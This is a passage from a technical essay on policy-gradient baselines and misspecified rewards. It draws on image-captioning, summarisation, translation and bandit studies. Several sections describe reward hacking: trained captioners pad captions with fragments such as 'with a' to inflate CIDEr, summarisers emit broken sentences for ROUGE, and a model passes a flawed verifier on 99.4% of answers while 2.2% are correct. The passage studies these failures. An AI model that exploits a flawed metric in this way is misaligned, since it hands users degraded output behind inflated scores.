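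Designers could use the same metric for two different purposes. If they want captions for a website, the unfinished caption C has an intended quality of 0.2, as before. If they are building a writing tool that starts a sentence for the user to finish, C is the best of the three captions, and the metric's scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.2 are exactly right.

1. What the designers want affects training only through r. The prompts, the starting model and all the settings are the same in both worlds.
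2. Both worlds are possible, given everything that the designers have put into the training program.
3. The record of the run so far, together with the random seed, fixes the next step of training.

Suppose both runs start from the same model and use the same seed. If their records match up to some step, then by the third premise both runs pick the same image and sample the same caption. The metric gives that caption the same score in both worlds, so the baseline, advantage and update are also the same. The records therefore still match one step later. By induction, they match throughout training, so both runs end with the same model, which is a success in the second world and a failure in the first.

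Anything computed from the record therefore has the same value in both worlds. This includes every baseline and learned critic, the gradient variance, and the model's entropy (how spread out its probabilities are). A monitor that raises an alarm in the first world also raises one in the second, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, as Moya and colleagues put it. They also show that knowing the verifier accepts some wrong answers would not help, because a different set of the accepted answers could be wrong and the record would be the same. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee to make wrongly accepted answers rarer without also making correct answers rarer in some world that fits the record.

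*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) had already proved a related theorem about agents whose observed reward may be corrupt. In one example, a robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower. The robot might suspect an error and bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the corrupt reward is the one for showering or the one for baking.

A rule such as "distrust the highest scores" would suppress C, which is correct in the first world, but the same rule does harm in the second. It works only if we guess the metric's errors correctly, and we cannot get that guess from r.

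Real projects break the first premise most often. Developers read samples, stop a run when the captions look odd, or choose between saved models by asking people to rate them. These steps bring information about the intended quality into the process from outside r, so the argument doesn't apply to them. The second premise would fail for a reward that fully captured what the designers wanted, but such rewards are hard to find. Even a checker for formal mathematics, as Gupta and Joshi point out, verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. That statement may still not express the problem someone meant to pose.

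### Whether prior knowledge breaks the tie

Designers always know more about their task than the two-worlds argument assumes. For example, people who caption photographs for a website know that they are not building a writing tool. Moya and colleagues accept this. Knowledge about the task can rule out some possible worlds, and if it rules out those that their proofs rely on, the proofs no longer apply.

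A common assumption is that the starting model, which has usually learned from human-written text, can be trusted. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes this assumption precise by defining a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy. In one example, average traffic speed is a proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. Once a policy drives in ways that people never do, the correlation no longer offers much assurance.

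This assumption alone does not distinguish the two caption worlds. The correlation between proxy reward and intended quality over the starting model's captions is positive in both, at about 0.43 in the first world and 1 in the second. Knowing the exact correlation would not be enough either. If the designers valued A at 0.48, B at 0.5 and C at 1.2, the correlation would again be about 0.43, but C would be the best caption by far. A more specific belief would distinguish them, for instance that the caption the starting model writes most often is at least as good as the rare ones. That belief ranks A at least as high as C, which rules out the second world.

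The objection is right that prior knowledge can break the tie, but it can't do so through a baseline. The knowledge has to enter training through a term that depends on the output, such as a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which helps only as far as that model can be trusted. A baseline must not depend on the output. If the designers paid people to rate every greedy caption and used those ratings as the baseline, they would have collected real information about intended quality, but the expected gradient would not change.

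### Contrastive rewards

Some researchers nevertheless claim that subtracting a term from the reward makes training robust to a faulty reward. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024), Shen, Zhang and colleagues have the model write up to five reference responses to each prompt before reinforcement learning begins, and the reward model scores them. During PPO training, they subtract the mean of these scores from the score of each new response to that prompt. They call the difference a contrastive reward and describe the subtracted term as a penalty on the reward model's uncertainty.

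The support for this is a theorem about rewards that are either 0 or 1. Let r\* be the correct reward for a response, c₀ the chance that the reward model gives 1 to a bad response, and c₁ the chance that it gives 0 to a good one. If r_ref is the reward of a single reference response, the theorem states that

E[r − r_ref] = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · Pr(r ≠ r_ref) · (2 Pr(r\* = 1) − 1).

Shen and colleagues interpret the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁ as the penalty. When the reward model is less reliable on a prompt, the contrastive reward is smaller and the prompt has less influence on training.

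The reference responses come from a fixed model before training begins, so their mean score depends only on the prompt. That makes it a baseline, and subtracting it does not change the expected gradient. If the error rates c₀ and c₁ are uniform within a prompt, unreliable prompts do count for less. This also happens in ordinary PPO, because a noisy verifier scales the expected gradient by 1 − c₀ − c₁ with or without the subtraction.

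The theorem also appears to be wrong as stated. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so new and reference responses get the same reward on average and the left-hand side is zero. But if 80% of responses are good and the reward model misjudges 10% of good responses and 10% of bad ones, the right-hand side is about 0.18. The proof wrongly assumes that the two responses' rewards agree equally often whether the new response is good or bad. In this example, they agree 69% of the time when it is good and 31% when it is bad.

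The reported gains still need an explanation. GPT-4 compared the new method's responses with PPO's, and human annotators decided the cases in which GPT-4 rated the two responses as tied or gave a different result when their order changed.

| Task | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 32.4% | 52.9% | 14.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 48.0% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| Summaries | 59.0% | 13.0% | 31.0% |
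| Safety dialogue (PKU) | 36.7% | 32.7% | 30.6% |

The figures here come from the paper's test of different numbers of reference responses, where the row for summaries adds up to 103%. For helpful dialogue, the paper's main results table gives 58.0% wins and 35.0% losses instead, but those figures are identical to the ones for a different comparison in the same table, so they may be a copying error. Shen and colleagues used 100 prompts for each of the first three tasks, so leads of 18 to 28 points are about two to three standard errors and probably not just luck in the choice of prompts.

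If the subtraction does not change the target, something else must explain the improvement. The explanations below are hypotheses, and the published experiments do not distinguish between them.

Lower variance is the obvious candidate, and Shen and colleagues list it themselves among the benefits. PPO already has a learned critic, but a critic can predict badly, and then a measured average for each prompt would help. The results fit this fairly well. With one reference response, the lead over PPO was about 3 points for both helpful dialogue and summaries. With five it was 18.5 and 28 points. An average of five scores is a less noisy baseline than a single score. (On harmless dialogue, however, one response did nearly as well as five.)

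Reward scaling might matter even more. The PPO code that Shen and colleagues built on divides rewards by a running standard deviation, which kept growing during training and so shrank the rewards. They found that this held learning back, so they removed it and instead multiplied the contrastive reward by λ, the running mean of the original reward divided by the running mean of the contrastive reward. Early in training the contrastive reward averages close to zero, so λ can be very large. A large λ makes updates bigger, but it also weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model relative to the reward, which changes the objective. The paper does not report a run of plain PPO with the same multiplier, which would be the natural test.

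Subtracting the prompt's average may also have made the critic easier to train, because it no longer has to learn that some prompts score higher than others, only how well the current response is going. But Shen and colleagues initialised the critic from the reward model, which should already be good at predicting the unsubtracted score, so the subtraction could instead have made training harder.

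### Advantages that sum to zero

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a different claim in *ERPO*, that normalising the advantages within a group prevents reward hacking. GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer the same advantage. ERPO adds a term for each token that depends partly on how uncertain the model was at that point. The model might increase this term by becoming more uncertain, without answering any better. To prevent this, ERPO normalises the combined advantages so that within each group they add up to zero and have a variance of one, which means one token's advantage can rise only if others fall.

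The zero-sum condition is a reasonable safeguard for the case Yu and colleagues had in mind. The model cannot raise all of its advantages at once, and the extra term cannot grow without limit. The model can "only reallocate credit among tokens", as they put it. But policy gradient works entirely by reallocating credit, and the condition limits the total without determining which tokens receive it.

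A group of ten captions in the same proportions as the policy's probabilities has five copies of A, four of B and one of C. The mean reward is 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.268. After normalisation, each A has an advantage of +0.67, each B has −1.20, and C has +1.42. Apart from rounding, these add up to zero and have a variance of one. C still has the largest advantage. In any group whose rewards are not all equal, the highest-scoring output has the largest advantage, which is positive because its score is above the mean. If that output exploits the metric, normalised advantages reinforce it.

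The condition gives no more protection later in training. Once the policy has shifted enough that a group contains nine copies of C and one of A, each C has an advantage of +0.33 and A, the only good caption, has −3.00. If all ten captions are C, every advantage is zero.

Yu and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured accuracy, so their experiments do not test the claim on a reward with a known flaw. Moya and colleagues tested such a reward with GRPO, whose advantages also sum to zero within a group. They trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

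## Captioning experiments with different baselines and one flawed metric

Rennie and colleagues trained captioning models on one metric with several baselines, and in other runs they kept the baseline and changed the metric. They were trying to improve captions, not to test whether a baseline can make up for a bad reward. Their results are still relevant to that question because training exploited a flaw in the metric until they fixed it.

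### One metric, three baselines

The models learned from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. A standard split of the data reserves 5,000 images for choosing between models and another 5,000 for the final test. Each model had an image network, which turned the photograph into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network, which generated the caption. In the simpler version, FC-2K, the recurrent network received one summary of the whole image. In Att2all, it could focus on different regions of the image for each word.

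Both versions first learned to predict the next word of human captions. For Att2all, the researchers ended this stage early so that the model would still try varied captions when reinforcement learning began. They then trained on CIDEr-D with no baseline, a learned baseline, or the self-critical baseline, which is the score of the model's greedy caption. They ran Att2all from four random seeds. The table gives CIDEr scores on the test images, multiplied by 100 as is usual.

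| Training | FC-2K | Att2all |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 90.9 | 97.9 (best single model) |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 101.9 | 110.4 ± 0.5 |
| REINFORCE, learned baseline | 104.9 | 113.2 ± 0.2 |
| REINFORCE, self-critical baseline | 106.3 | 113.8 ± 0.3 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the metric rather than from the baselines. For FC-2K, REINFORCE without a baseline gained 11.0 points over next-word prediction. A learned baseline added 3.0 points, and the self-critical baseline added another 1.4.

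For Att2all, the benefit of using a baseline is well supported because it is several times the spread between seeds. The self-critical baseline's lead over the learned one is less certain. The lead is 0.6 points over four seeds, and Rennie and colleagues report only that p is below 0.1, a threshold they don't report meeting for ROUGE.

These results are consistent with the proof that a baseline does not change the expected gradient. All the runs used noisy steps to increase the same average score, and a run with less noise usually increases it more in the same time.

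The researchers also measured Att2all's gradient variance on the training images. It was generally lower with the self-critical baseline than with the learned one, and they credit this for the self-critical baseline's better scores. During the first pass through the images, however, the self-critical baseline gave much higher variance. A model trained only on next-word prediction writes far worse captions when it samples words than when it takes the most probable word each time, so most samples scored well below the second kind of caption, called the greedy caption. Its score, which serves as the baseline, was therefore probably far above the optimal baseline, which makes the updates noisier.

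### One baseline, four metrics

Rennie and colleagues also trained FC-2K on each of four metrics in turn and scored every resulting model on all four.

| Trained on | METEOR | CIDEr | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 24.1 | 90.9 | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| METEOR | 25.9 | 80.5 | 51.3 | 25.3 |
| CIDEr | 25.5 | 106.3 | 54.3 | 31.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 24.5 | 97.7 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
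| BLEU | 24.6 | 94.4 | 53.9 | 33.2 |

The model trained on each metric scored best on that metric. Training on METEOR raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but left the other three scores lower than before reinforcement learning began, with CIDEr falling from 90.9 to 80.5. Training on CIDEr raised METEOR to 25.5, so training on METEOR instead added only 0.4 points of METEOR and left CIDEr 25.8 points lower. In the same network, going without a baseline lowered CIDEr by only 4.4 points.

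The self-critical baseline could not correct this because it is always a score on the training metric. During METEOR training, it was the greedy caption's METEOR score, which does not directly measure performance on CIDEr.

All four columns are proxies, however, so a fall in CIDEr doesn't prove that people would like the captions less. The table shows only that the choice of reward determined how each score changed. The researchers also trained on several metrics at once, but found no mixture that did better overall than CIDEr alone.

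### Captions that end in "with a"

CIDEr-D counts matching n-grams, and a scoring program may ignore the end of a caption because it is not a word. In that case, "a dog in a park" and "a dog in a park with a" differ only by two words that also occur in many human captions. Rennie and colleagues found that fragments such as "with a" and "and a" dominated the gains in the metric, despite CIDEr-D's length penalty and its cap on repeated n-grams.

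To fix this, the researchers counted the end-of-sentence marker as a word. A finished caption now earns credit for "park" followed by the marker, because human captions end that way too. People don't end captions with "a", so n-grams containing "a" followed by the marker match nothing. The change substantially lowered the reward for incomplete sentences and, by their account, "completely resolved this issue".

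They also had to attach the reward to the first end marker the model produces. Without a reward for that marker, the model has no incentive to finish its sentences, and the captions run on. Rewarding words after the marker would also be a mistake, because the finished system stops writing there.

In the three-caption example, suppose that counting the end marker cuts the score of the broken caption C from 1.2 to 0.4. The mean reward falls from 0.82 to 0.74, and the expected gradient for C's logit changes from +0.038 to 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.74) = −0.034. This change of sign, which no choice of baseline could have produced, means that training now makes C less probable.

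The self-critical baseline can penalize the good caption. Once the greedy caption is a fragment, its inflated score of 1.2 becomes the baseline. The complete caption A scores only 1.0, so its advantage is negative, and each time the model samples A, the update makes A less likely.

To notice the problem in the first place, somebody presumably had to read some captions, since the score itself was rising.

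The problem appeared again a year later in *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (Phan, Henter and colleagues, 2017), whose models wrote captions such as "a girl is applying makeup to her" and "a woman is talking to a". The researchers suspected that each caption's last two words were common enough in human captions to influence the CIDEr reward. They borrowed the fix of adding the end marker to the human captions when computing the reward, and report that it prevented most of these incomplete sentences.

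In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) counted the bad endings in captions from models they trained with the self-critical baseline on CIDEr, with and without attention to image regions. They do not say whether their reward included the end marker, but the results suggest that it did not. One caption, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1, well above the model's average.

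| Model and training | CIDEr | Bad endings | CIDEr with bad endings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention, next-word prediction | 89.8 | 0% | |
| No attention, self-critical | 101.8 | 46.4% | 96.1 |
| Attention, next-word prediction | 95.1 | 0% | |
| Attention, self-critical | 105.7 | 43.7% | 100.8 |

Models trained on next-word prediction produced no bad endings, but after reinforcement learning nearly half of the captions had them. Trimming the endings lowered CIDEr by 5.7 points without attention and 4.9 with it, which means nearly half of the gain from reinforcement learning came from these fragments. The rest of the gain remained after trimming, so the metric was also rewarding something else, possibly better descriptions. On MSCOCO's online test server, 72.7% of the attention model's captions had bad endings.

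Guo and colleagues kept the same reward but restricted what the model could write. They collected every four-word sequence that occurred at least five times in the human training captions. During sampling, the model could choose a word only if it completed one of these sequences. This cut the choice at each step from more than 9,000 words to 56 on average. Bad endings disappeared, presumably because hardly any human caption stops after "with a".

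With the four-word constraint, the attention model scored 102.0, below the unconstrained model's 105.7 but above the 100.8 that model scored after its captions were trimmed. A version that used a small language model to rule out improbable words scored 105.9, also without bad endings. On the test server, the unconstrained model still scored highest, with 109.3 against 104.7 for the four-word constraint and 104.3 for the language model. A developer choosing by CIDEr alone would therefore have picked the unconstrained model, even though it left almost three in four captions unfinished.

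### Later baselines

Researchers have kept looking for better captioning baselines. The table compares several with the greedy caption's reward. Scores from different studies are not comparable because the data and networks differ.

| Study | Alternative to the greedy baseline | CIDEr, greedy | CIDEr, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Mean score of the human captions | 53.4 | 53.6 |
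| Phan and colleagues | Mean score of 20 sampled captions | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| Luo, UpDown network, five seeds | Leave-one-out mean | 127.3 | 127.9 |
| Luo, Transformer network | Leave-one-out mean | 126.6 | 129.6 |
| Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* | GRPO | 97.6 | 100.0 |

Phan and colleagues used a dataset of 10,000 videos with 20 human captions each. Their first alternative baseline scores each human caption against the others for the same video and averages the scores. This average is a valid baseline because it depends only on the video, and the program can compute it before training. Since training no longer requires scoring a greedy caption, a batch took 5.3 seconds instead of 10.4.

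They got their highest score using a baseline equal to the mean score of the 20 captions the model had just sampled. They warn that this may bias the gradient. If the mean includes each caption's own score, as seems likely, this only scales the expected gradient by 19/20.

The other metrics fell as CIDEr rose. Before reinforcement learning, the video model had a CIDEr score of 49.7 and a BLEU-4 score of 44.1. Training on CIDEr raised CIDEr by about 4 points with all three baselines and lowered BLEU-4 to between 41.4 and 42.2. The baseline with the highest CIDEr had the lowest BLEU-4. These differences between baselines are small and may be chance, but none of the three prevented the drop in BLEU-4.

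Luo made the cleanest comparison. Both methods used the same number of samples and the same pretrained models, and the leave-one-out baseline scored 0.2 to 0.8 points higher on CIDEr across all five seeds. It also scored higher on each of four network designs, with the largest lead on the Transformer. It stayed ahead with a larger batch and longer training, which Luo tried on only one design.

Liang's GRPO result is much weaker evidence about baselines, because GRPO also divides advantages by their standard deviation, limits the size of each update and penalises drift from the starting model. The GRPO run also sampled five captions per image, while the self-critical run sampled one. Liang presents GRPO as more efficient because it trained for 5 passes through the data instead of 20. But GRPO's "update step" was set to 20, which probably means 20 updates for each batch, so it may well have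 made more updates in total.

On a smaller dataset, Flickr8k, Liang's self-critical run raised CIDEr from 34.2 to 36.6, but METEOR fell from 17.2 to 16.4. GRPO raised both scores. Liang also saw scores collapse suddenly in some self-critical runs but not with GRPO. One or more of the changes could be responsible.

These comparisons used only automatic metrics, but Rennie and colleagues also read their captions, and some had improved a great deal. For a photograph of a boat in an odd place, a group of four attention models wrote "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it" before reinforcement learning and "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building" afterwards. The simpler FC-2K models went from "a couple of bikes parked next to each other" to "a statue of a man on a bike with a building", which is just as wrong, yet their confidence rose from a typical probability per word of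 about 0.37 to 0.69. The researchers chose these few examples themselves, so they cannot settle whether the captions improved on average.

### What human raters thought

The clearest evidence that a steady optimiser can make text worse comes from summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, using the self-critical baseline with ROUGE-L as the reward. They also trained a mixed version that added the usual next-word prediction loss to the reinforcement learning loss.

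For 100 test articles, five people per summary rated readability and relevance from 1 to 10 without knowing which system had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only with reinforcement learning scored highest on both ROUGE measures but received the lowest human ratings. Its summaries' most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences towards the end. One summary about a Formula 1 race trailed off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary's ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the next-word model's summary of the same article and 44.00 for the mixed model's. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the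 reward. The resulting summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

The mixed model used the same reward and the same type of baseline, but people preferred it on both counts. The difference was its added next-word loss, which favours text that resembles human summaries and so changes the target of training. The abstract can mislead a quick reader because it credits "our model" with both the 41.16 ROUGE-1 score and better summaries according to human evaluation, but the model with that score was the one people liked least. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) excludes a pure reinforcement learning model, apparently this one, from its comparison because its output was hard to read.

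The result was milder in machine translation. For *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Google researchers trained an English-to-French model on 36 million sentence pairs by next-word prediction, then refined it with a reward called GLEU, which is similar to BLEU but designed for single sentences. GLEU counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the human translation, divides that count by the total number of such runs in each text, and takes the smaller result. The baseline was the mean reward of 15 sampled translations. The researchers also kept a next-word term in the objective to stabilise training.

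Combining eight refined models gave a BLEU score of 41.16, up from 40.35 for eight unrefined ones. Human raters compared translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. They gave the unrefined system 4.46, the refined one 4.44, and human translations 4.82.

The researchers suggest that 500 sentences may be too few, that a gain of 0.81 BLEU points may be too small for people to notice, and that BLEU may not match what people value. The ratings don't show which of these explanations are correct, and a difference of 0.02 isn't evidence that the translations got worse. But the result made the researchers doubt that reinforcement learning improved anything except BLEU, so they left it out of their experiments on Google's much larger production datasets.

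Two features of the objective may explain why translation avoided the collapse in readability, though nobody tested either. The next-word term kept the model close to human translations, and GLEU penalizes padding because extra words that match nothing reduce the matching share of the output.

In a human evaluation of captioning, Guo and colleagues showed ten volunteers pairs of captions for 200 test images, one from the self-critical attention model and one from the model with the four-word constraint. The constrained model won 400 of the 1,000 votes and lost 251, with 349 ties, although its CIDEr score was 3.7 points lower. Each image received about five votes, which are not independent. Even if each image's votes counted as one, the lead would be about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. The constraint may not explain all of it, because the constrained model was also trained differently,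 with updates only on the best of ten sampled captions.

Changing the reward can also produce captions that people prefer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained a model on a reward that adds CIDEr to SPICE, a metric meant to check that a caption is faithful to the image. Human raters strongly preferred its captions to those of the same model trained by next-word prediction or on the standard MSCOCO metrics.

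The rated systems in these comparisons differed in their objective, in the words they could use, or in whether they had been trained with reinforcement learning. The experiments that compared baselines on a fixed reward collected no ratings. Other researchers may have collected ratings for such a comparison, but these studies don't show whether Luo's extra 3.0 points of CIDEr on the Transformer made the captions better or worse to a reader, or whether two baselines that reach the same CIDEr score produce equally good captions.

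A direct test would start several runs from one model, vary only the baseline, and have people rate captions blind, both after equal numbers of updates and at equal CIDEr scores. For a cheaper test without raters, researchers could deliberately leave the end marker out of the reward, train with each baseline, and count how many captions end in "with a" as CIDEr rises. The proof implies that the first update will, on average, push the model equally towards these fragments under every valid baseline, but it does not establish how quickly they will become common in each run.

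## Whether a baseline can change where training ends

A baseline can change which policy training produces, even though it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Each update follows a gradient estimated from a few samples, and the baseline affects that estimate. The update then changes which outputs the policy will sample next, so two runs with different baselines can end with different policies.

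The three captions are consistent with this. A run could stall near "always A" or "always B", where the expected gradient is almost zero, although only "always C" maximises the proxy reward. The objective J_r determines the maximum, but where a run ends also depends on the random seed, the step size, the number of steps and the baseline.

### Equal variance, different endpoints

Chung, Thomas and colleagues tested this on bandits in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020). A bandit is a choice between several options, called arms, each of which gives a reward. When captioning a single image, each possible caption is an arm.

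Their main example has three arms that always pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy has one logit per arm, and it starts with about 88% of its probability on the worst arm, 12% on the 0.7 arm and only 0.6% on the best. They trained it with a variant of REINFORCE called the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the arm drawn. If the policy draws arm a, that arm's logit changes by

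α (r(a) − b) / π(a),

where α is the step size, here 0.025, and the other logits stay put. Since the policy draws arm a with probability π(a), the logit's average change is α(r(a) − b). A baseline therefore lowers every logit by the same αb on average. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the softmax probabilities as they were, so the baseline again drops out of the expected update.

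Chung and colleagues first computed this update's minimum-variance baseline, b\*, which changes as the policy changes. They then compared it with b\* − ½ and b\* + ½. The last two are equally far from b\*, so at any given policy they produce equally noisy updates.

They trained the policy 15 times with each baseline. With b\* + ½, every run ended on the best arm. With b\* − ½ and with b\* itself, some runs settled on the 0.7 arm. The mean reward, which is not the minimum-variance baseline here, also led to the best arm, though slowly. A repeat with 40 runs per baseline showed the same pattern: many runs failed with b\* − ½ and some failed with b\*. When the policy started with equal probabilities, b\* did very well, but some runs with b\* − ½ still failed.

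Variance at a given policy can't explain the difference between b\* − ½ and b\* + ½. (Once the runs have drifted apart, their policies differ, and so may their variances.)

### How a low baseline leads to early commitment

The signs of the advantages explain more. If the policy starts with equal probabilities, b\* is about 0.57, and the three baselines give these advantages:

| Arm drawn | b\* − ½ = 0.07 | b\* = 0.57 | b\* + ½ = 1.07 |
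|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 | +0.93 | +0.43 | −0.07 |
| Pays 0.7 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.37 |
| Pays 0 | −0.07 | −0.57 | −1.07 |

The gaps between the arms are the same in every column, so the expected update is too. But a run draws one arm at a time. Under the low baseline, an unlucky run can go as follows.

1. The policy draws the 0.7 arm. Its advantage is positive, so its logit rises, although a better arm exists.
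2. The 0.7 arm is now more probable, so the policy is more likely to draw it again and raise it further.
3. The best arm's logit has not changed, but its probability has fallen because the 0.7 arm has taken a larger share.
4. The policy now seldom draws the best arm, and only a draw of that arm could raise its logit.

Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. Under the high baseline, any arm the policy draws becomes less probable, but better arms lose less probability. The policy therefore keeps sampling other arms, which can slow learning but makes the policy less likely to get stuck.

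A two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 shows how often early commitment can happen. With a baseline of −1, even the zero-reward arm has an advantage of +1. At three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the zero-reward arm (100 runs of 200 steps per step size). Chung and colleagues prove that any negative constant baseline gives a positive probability of drawing the zero-reward arm forever.

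In that bandit, b\* is Dayan's baseline. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient still reaches the better arm if the baseline differs from b\* by less than 1 in either direction. If the baseline is more than 1 below b\*, training can end at the wrong arm. If it is 1 or more above b\*, they can prove only that the better arm's probability gets arbitrarily close to 1 at some point, not that it stays there.

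With three arms, even the minimum-variance baseline can fail to lead to the best arm. At 0.57 it is below 0.7, so each draw of the 0.7 arm makes that arm more probable. If the policy keeps drawing it, b\* falls towards 0.5 and the arm's advantage grows. A baseline between the two highest rewards, such as 0.85, avoids this problem. Drawing the best arm raises its logit, and drawing either of the others lowers the logit of the arm drawn, so every draw makes the best arm more probable. Chung and colleagues prove that such a baseline leads to the best arm with probability 1, despite its higher variance. Choosing it, however, requires rough knowledge of the two highest rewards.

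### Why the mean reward works

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) measures how aggressive an update is by how fast an arm's probability would approach 1 if the policy happened to draw that arm every time. The dividing line is a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of steps. If the chance of drawing any other arm shrinks as 1/t, the chances add up to infinity, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does, and the policy is certain to draw another arm eventually. If the chance shrinks fast enough for the sum to be finite, for example by half at each step, the policy may never draw another arm.

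Without a baseline, the natural gradient can settle on a suboptimal arm when rewards are positive. Each draw of an arm adds at least a fixed amount to its logit, so repeated draws shrink the probability of the other arms exponentially.

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that subtracting the policy's current mean reward solves this. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policy draws a mediocre arm 99% of the time. The mean reward is then within 0.01 of that arm's reward, so drawing it again gives an advantage of at most 0.01. This advantage shrinks as the arm's probability rises. Even if the policy draws nothing else, the arm's logit grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, t. The other arms' probability therefore falls no faster than 1/t, so the policy eventually tries them. When it finds a better one,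 the mean reward rises above the mediocre arm's reward, and from then on drawing the mediocre arm makes it less probable.

With this baseline, the natural gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1, and the expected shortfall from the best reward shrinks at a rate of 1/t, so ten times as many steps leave about a tenth of the shortfall.

The variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. If an arm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn, drawing it moves its logit by 1,000 times its advantage. Multiplying the square of that change by the chance of the draw gives an expected squared change of 1,000 times the squared advantage, which grows without limit as the probability falls. Only the version without a baseline can fail, even though both have unbounded variance. Mei, Chung and colleagues therefore attribute the baseline's success to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance.

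The guarantee gives little indication of how long a run needs to be. In one of the paper's simulations with 20 arms, the best arm had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95, and the rewards were very noisy. The policy started with 88% of its probability on the second-best arm and stayed near that arm for about 8 million steps before moving to the best one.

The proof also assumes that the program knows the exact mean reward and, when rewards are noisy, uses the true rewards to set the step size. Mei, Chung and colleagues leave estimated baselines, the kind developers have in practice, as an open question. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, says that a 2022 result, apparently this one, relies on an unrealistic baseline.

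### How much carries over to language models

The failures above concern the natural gradient. The ordinary gradient, which Rennie and colleagues used for captions, makes smaller updates because it does not divide by the probability of the output. Chung and colleagues prove that it reaches the better of two arms under any bounded baseline if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that it reaches the best of any number of arms with no baseline, at any constant step size, if no two arms have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this result to policies whose logits are linear functions of given features, under some conditions on the features.

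These theorems describe what happens if training never stops, but real runs stop. *Small steps no more* also includes simulations of a four-armed bandit, with ten runs of a million steps at each of four step sizes. At step sizes of 1 and 10, all the runs reached the best arm. At 100, one of the ten was still far from it at the end, and at 1,000, three were. In theory these runs would eventually reach the best arm, but a developer who stopped one of them after a million steps would have a policy that almost always chooses a worse arm.

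Small steps help, but the safe step size depends on rewards that are unknown in advance. Lattimore's *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) proves that policy gradient without a baseline loses little reward over a run if the step size is small compared with the square of the gap between the two best arms. His earlier paper, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), shows for a continuous-time version that a step size too large by this standard can make the losses grow in proportion to the length of the run. He remarks there that even in this simple setting, only the two-armed case is properly understood.

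The baseline also affects finite runs with the ordinary gradient. Chung and colleagues tested that gradient on the bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from equal probabilities. All runs reached the best arm in the time allowed, except some with the low baseline.

In tasks with many steps, the evidence is mixed. Chung and colleagues trained policies to find goals in a small grid of four rooms, where the most valuable goal was the furthest away. With the natural gradient, low baselines made the policy settle sooner, often on worse behavior, and the lowest left it unable to reach any goal in time. With the ordinary gradient, baselines an equal distance above and below b\* made little difference. When the researchers scaled that distance to the size of the advantages, the higher baseline kept the policy more varied but lowered its reward. They write that they do not fully understand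 why the two methods differ.

A captioning model is very different from these cases, because it has so many possible captions that most runs will never sample the best one. Lattimore's bound on the lost reward grows with the number of arms, so it isn't useful at that scale. The captions also share parameters, so making one more probable changes the probabilities of others. Mei, Dai and colleagues note that people often interpret PPO as a natural-gradient method. That makes early commitment a reasonable worry for chatbots, but a theorem about three independent logits doesn't establish that chatbots commit early.

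Early commitment might explain part of the difference between baselines in the captioning experiments. Without a baseline, nearly every advantage is positive, whereas the self-critical baseline makes most of them negative at first, which should discourage early commitment. Rennie and colleagues' runs without a baseline scored lower, but the final scores don't show whether those runs learned more slowly or settled on worse captions.

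### Reaching the wrong arm reliably

In all of these results, the "best" arm is the one with the highest reward. If the reward is misspecified, a baseline that reliably leads training to that arm may lead it to an exploit.

The three captions make a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1.0 for the complete caption A, 0.5 for the vague caption B and 1.2 for the broken caption C. Suppose training uses the natural gradient with a fairly large step size of 0.5 and starts from probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

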